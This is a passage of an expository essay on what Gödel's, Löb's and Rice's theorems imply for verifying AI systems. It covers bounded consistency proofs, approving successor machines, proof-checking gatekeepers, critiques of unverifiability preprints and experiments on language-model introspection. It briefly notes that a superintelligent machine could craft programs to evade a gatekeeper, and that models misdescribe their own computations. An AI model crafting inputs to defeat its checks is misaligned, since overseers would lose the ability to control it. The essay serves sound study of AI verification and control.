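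Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some compliant program of about n bits. But a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, so it need not classify every program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstacle came from programs built to defeat the check, not from typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, since a superintelligent machine could write such programs to evade a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could refuse every program that arrives without a checkable proof, and the machine would then have to find the proofs.

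Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, which is also true of an ordinary laptop. We can run any program on the laptop inside a second program that examines each instruction and stops the computer before it carries out a forbidden one. The combination never carries out a forbidden instruction, whatever the inner program does. A machine with this design and access to its own code can prove that it will never open the safe, even if it can predict nothing else about its behaviour.

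The method works only if a program can recognise the forbidden act before it happens. Opening a safe may correspond to one instruction, but harming people does not, since the same e-mail may be harmless to one reader and ruinous to another. To prove that a machine will do no harm, someone would first have to define harm in terms of the machine's inputs and outputs, and even a solution to the halting problem would not provide that definition.

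## Which limits remain when time and memory are finite

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proofs of any length, but a real machine will write only a limited number of symbols before it wears out or someone switches it off. It may need to know only that it won't reach a contradiction in that time, not that its formal system contains none.

### A contradiction out of reach

Let Con(n) be the arithmetical sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it proves this sentence for every particular n, because a proof in T can check all the strings of up to n symbols. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are already about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to check when n = 100. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether T also has proofs of these sentences whose length grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. Pudlák proved in the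 1980s that it does, as he reports in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

The proof uses the same idea as Artemov's procedure for single derivations. T defines truth for sentences of up to n symbols and proves that every line of a proof of up to n symbols is true, so no such proof ends in 0=1. The whole proof stays short because the truth definition is not much longer than n symbols.

Friedman had already proved a lower bound on the length of these proofs. Let D(n) be a sentence equivalent to "no proof of D(n) has n or fewer symbols". If D(n) had such a proof, it would be false, and T would also prove its negation. So if T is consistent, D(n) is true and its shortest proof has more than n symbols. Formalizing this argument in T gives a derivation of D(n) in a few lines from Con(m), where m is a fixed power of n. A very short proof of Con(m) would therefore give a proof of D(n)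 with n or fewer symbols, which is impossible. So every proof of Con(n) has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε above zero.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved the single statement that Con(n) holds for all n, it could prove any particular case by substituting the number, which adds only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof would have fewer than n^ε symbols, contradicting the bound.

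Pudlák gives a sharper lower bound, which grows like n/(log n)², for a proof system that lets us name an object once we have shown that it exists. A machine that writes a billion symbols a second for a century produces about 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. If we use logarithms to base 2 and assume a constant factor of 1, a proof that the machine will meet no contradiction in that time needs at least 8 × 10¹⁴ symbols. Writing it would take the machine about ten days or longer.

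The machine can produce such a proof without searching for it. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out the proofs of Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on in polynomial time, and even a weak theory proves that the program works for every n. The machine still cannot combine these cases into a proof that T is consistent, for the same reason that Artemov's procedure does not yield one.

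A proof of Con(n) in T, like any system's proof of its own consistency, is poor evidence for anyone who doubts T. If T had a thousand-symbol proof of a contradiction, it would also have a proof of Con(n) for n = 3 × 10¹⁸ that was only slightly longer. The result is useful to a machine that already acts on proofs in T and is reasoning about a successor that does the same.

### Approving a successor with a limited budget

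A parent machine that approves a successor needs the step from "my system proves A" to A, and by Löb's theorem it can justify that step only when it can already prove A. A limit on length changes this. For any sentence A and any number n, T proves

if T proves A in at most n symbols, then A.

If A has such a proof, T proves A. If A has no such proof, T can verify this by checking every string, and the implication holds trivially. The truth definition again gives a much shorter proof, which covers all sentences of up to n symbols at once. A parent can therefore approve, without examining each action it might take, a successor that never writes a proof longer than n symbols.

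This approval must fit within the parent's own budget. Suppose that approving a successor with a budget of n symbols takes n² symbols. A machine with a budget of 10¹⁶ symbols can then approve a successor with 10⁸, which can approve one with 10⁴, which can approve one with 100, so the chain of approvals ends after a few generations. If approval took only slightly more than n symbols, the budgets would shrink far more slowly. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, know of no answer to whether a proof of Con(n) can be as short as about n symbols. It is therefore also open whether a machine could approve a successor with as large a budget as its own.

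Approving a successor with stronger axioms probably requires much longer proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a formal system T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" is free of contradictions up to a given length. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who accepts only a weak system and only statements about proofs of limited length. If this kind of conjecture holds, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might still think it worthwhile to search for a contradiction. A proof of the conjecture for weaker systems is a long way off, because it would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve.

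### Löb's theorem with a length limit

In *A parametric, resource-bounded generalization of Löb's theorem* (2019), Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖA for "T proves A in at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that T proves, for all k from some point on,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the limit f(k) grows faster than log k. Then T proves p(k) for all k from some point on. The theorem assumes that T can write and check proofs about its own proofs efficiently.

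This is compatible with what the parent can do, because Critch's hypothesis is a single proof that covers every k. Adding about log k symbols to that proof gives a proof for any particular k that is short enough to fit within the limit f(k), so Löb's argument works as before. The parent, by contrast, approves one budget at a time, and each approval is longer than the last. A machine can therefore trust its successor's proofs up to a particular length, but it cannot adopt the general principle "for every k, trust proofs of up to f(k) symbols" unless it can already prove nearly everything it would learn from that principle.

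This kind of self-trust is sometimes harmless. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k. The program's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Since k grows faster than log k, Critch's theorem applies, and for large k, p(k) has a proof short enough for both copies to find. Duclaux and colleagues rework the result for a fully specified system, Peano arithmetic with two extra constants for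 the two actions.

A failed search is harder to reason about than a successful one. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, making the proved statement false. So in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is then true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer, although a longer proof exists. Therefore, no general method can certify the failure of every failed search within that search's own budget.

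In a tournament of eight programs, the outcomes of two of DupocBot's matches depend on whether it can find such a certificate in time. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether it can, so they analyse both cases. The same difficulty affects a parent whose successor refrains from a dangerous action only because it has found no proof that the action is good. With a length limit, the parent can prove that the successor's search will fail, but the proof may require more than the successor's whole search budget.

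### Verified proof checkers

Engineers already use one program to verify that another reasons correctly. In 2006, John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify its own logic, in two versions. In one, he removed the axiom of infinity from the logic being verified, and in the other, he added an axiom to the logic doing the verifying. In both, the verifying system is stronger than the verified one, as Gödel's second theorem requires. Candle, a later system, extends the verification of HOL Light to the machine code that runs it. The MetaCoq project verified a checker for the proof assistant Coq in Coq. It had to assume that every computation in Coq's logic finishes, because proving this in Coq would also prove Coq consistent.

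Milawa, which Jared Davis built, comes closest to a machine that replaces its own reasoning. It starts with a small, simple proof checker. A user can install a faster one after proving that whenever the new checker accepts a statement, the original system has a proof of it. Milawa can then accept statements without writing out their proofs in the original system, which Weaver's machine could not do with its assistant's report.

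Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because Milawa follows the rule "once you have proved that A is provable, accept A" and does not have to prove the reflection principle. In a sound system the rule adds no theorems, since a proof that A is provable means that A really has a proof. As with Weaver's rule for permitting actions, someone has to know that the system is sound before building in the rule, since adding it to PA* would lead to 0=1. Davis and Magnus Myreen proved Milawa sound, including its machine code, in the separate and stronger logic of the proof assistant HOL4.

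Such proofs still assume that the stronger logic is consistent, that the processor behaves as its mathematical model does, and that the theorem expresses what the designers wanted. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in the Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues. Lean's kernel checks every step, so it does not matter who wrote them, but readers still have to trust the kernel, three standard axioms, a library of mathematical logic and ten definitions. If one of those definitions described the game wrongly, the kernel would still accept the proofs.

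### No method for all systems, and no proof for this one

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 conclude from the classical theorems that nobody can certify general intelligence or its safety. Many of them overlook that Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify.

Gödel's theorem supplies particular programs that are harmless but that a given formal system cannot prove harmless. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory and opens a safe if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the program will never open the safe, but set theory cannot prove this. If the program will be scrapped after examining proofs of up to n symbols, however, set theory can prove that the safe will stay shut. By Pudlák's result, the length of that proof grows only polynomially with n,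 although the program would need exponentially many steps to examine all the proofs.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that we can in principle check any one finite system. It then applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves, assuming that the method of modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under that assumption, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. This result is correct, but it does not support the preprint's conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

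As a counterexample, call a program safe if it answers every question and never answers 13, and let each upgrade add 1 to all of a program's answers. A program that always answers 12 is safe but becomes unsafe after one upgrade, so the theorem applies to this kind of upgrade. But a program that always answers 14 will answer 15 after one upgrade, 16 after two, and so on. We can easily prove that it will always be safe, even though it never stops changing.

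The preprint also argues that a second machine cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the machine it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own. A gatekeeper that demands a checkable proof is a counterexample, because a simple checker such as Lean's kernel can check proofs it could never find. Another of the preprint's theorems, that an evolving system can evade any limited inspection, assumes that the inspector sees only the system's answers to finitely many inputs and never reads its code.

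*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence as a high enough probability of success on tasks drawn from a given distribution, within a given budget. It uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide which agents qualify. But the usual proof of Rice's theorem builds an agent that first runs an arbitrary program, and this breaks the budget because the program may never stop. If there are finitely many tasks and each run has a fixed number of steps, we can calculate an agent's score by running it on every task. With infinitely many tasks, whether an agent meets the exact threshold may be undecidable, but showing this would need a different proof, and we could still estimate the score from a sample.

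Majumdar also concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on a machine certifying its own generality. Even if his theorem held, it would only rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent. A machine does not need such a procedure to certify itself or one successor.

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (2026), Majumdar considers a series of systems, each of which solves every task that the previous one solved, with a fixed distribution of tasks. He proves that the gains must shrink towards zero. They shrink only because the share of solved tasks can never exceed 100 per cent. The theorem does not limit how quickly the systems can improve, so a series that jumped from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in a single step would satisfy it. Majumdar says that the logical theorems play no part in this proof. Separately, he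 uses Rosser's theorem to show that every system leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted, and infers that the system cannot solve that sentence. This inference is mistaken, because a system may answer questions by means other than proof. For example, a trial-and-error machine can settle on the right answer to such a sentence without proving it.

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines Gödel's second theorem and the halting problem with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some physical systems. He claims that a machine cannot in general calculate how far ahead it can predict. He writes in his proof sketch that the question "relates to the halting problem" but never shows how to turn one into the other. A machine's inability to prove its own consistency also does not stop it from proving facts about a particular forecast. For example, one simple chaotic system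 doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part, so any small error doubles too. If a machine knows the starting number to within a millionth and tolerates an error of a tenth, it can work out in advance that it can predict 16 steps ahead. There may be no method for calculating this limit in every chaotic system, but his sketch does not prove that there is none.

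Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem does follow from its definitions, although those are very strict.

### What language models can report about themselves

Experiments on language models instead test whether a model's statements about itself are accurate. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. They then trained a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly in only 31.8 per cent. If Llama had merely learned a pattern from those records, GPT-4o should have predicted its behaviour equally well. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those with long answers.

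Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. These models had no special training in self-prediction, which may explain part of the difference.

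In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice changes made directly to their internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word produces inside a model, added that pattern while the model was working on something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the pattern, he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and strength that worked best, and almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing. So these reports depend to some extent on the model's internal state, but the model misses most injections. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and may do better.

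Models also describe their own methods wrongly. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Incompleteness explains none of these failures. The theorems force an error only when every possible answer makes itself false, as with the machine that always turns the opposite way to the one it announces. The experiments included no such questions. Llama's second character does not depend on what Llama predicts about it, so a correct prediction always exists. Training also made the predictions more accurate, which would have been impossible if a theorem forced the errors.

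The limits on the time available for forecasting may be more relevant. A model that has to predict some feature of its own long answer in a single word does far less computation than it would in writing the answer, so it will often have to guess unless it finds a shortcut. But if it could run a copy of itself on the hypothetical prompt, with the random choices switched off, it could read the feature off the result.
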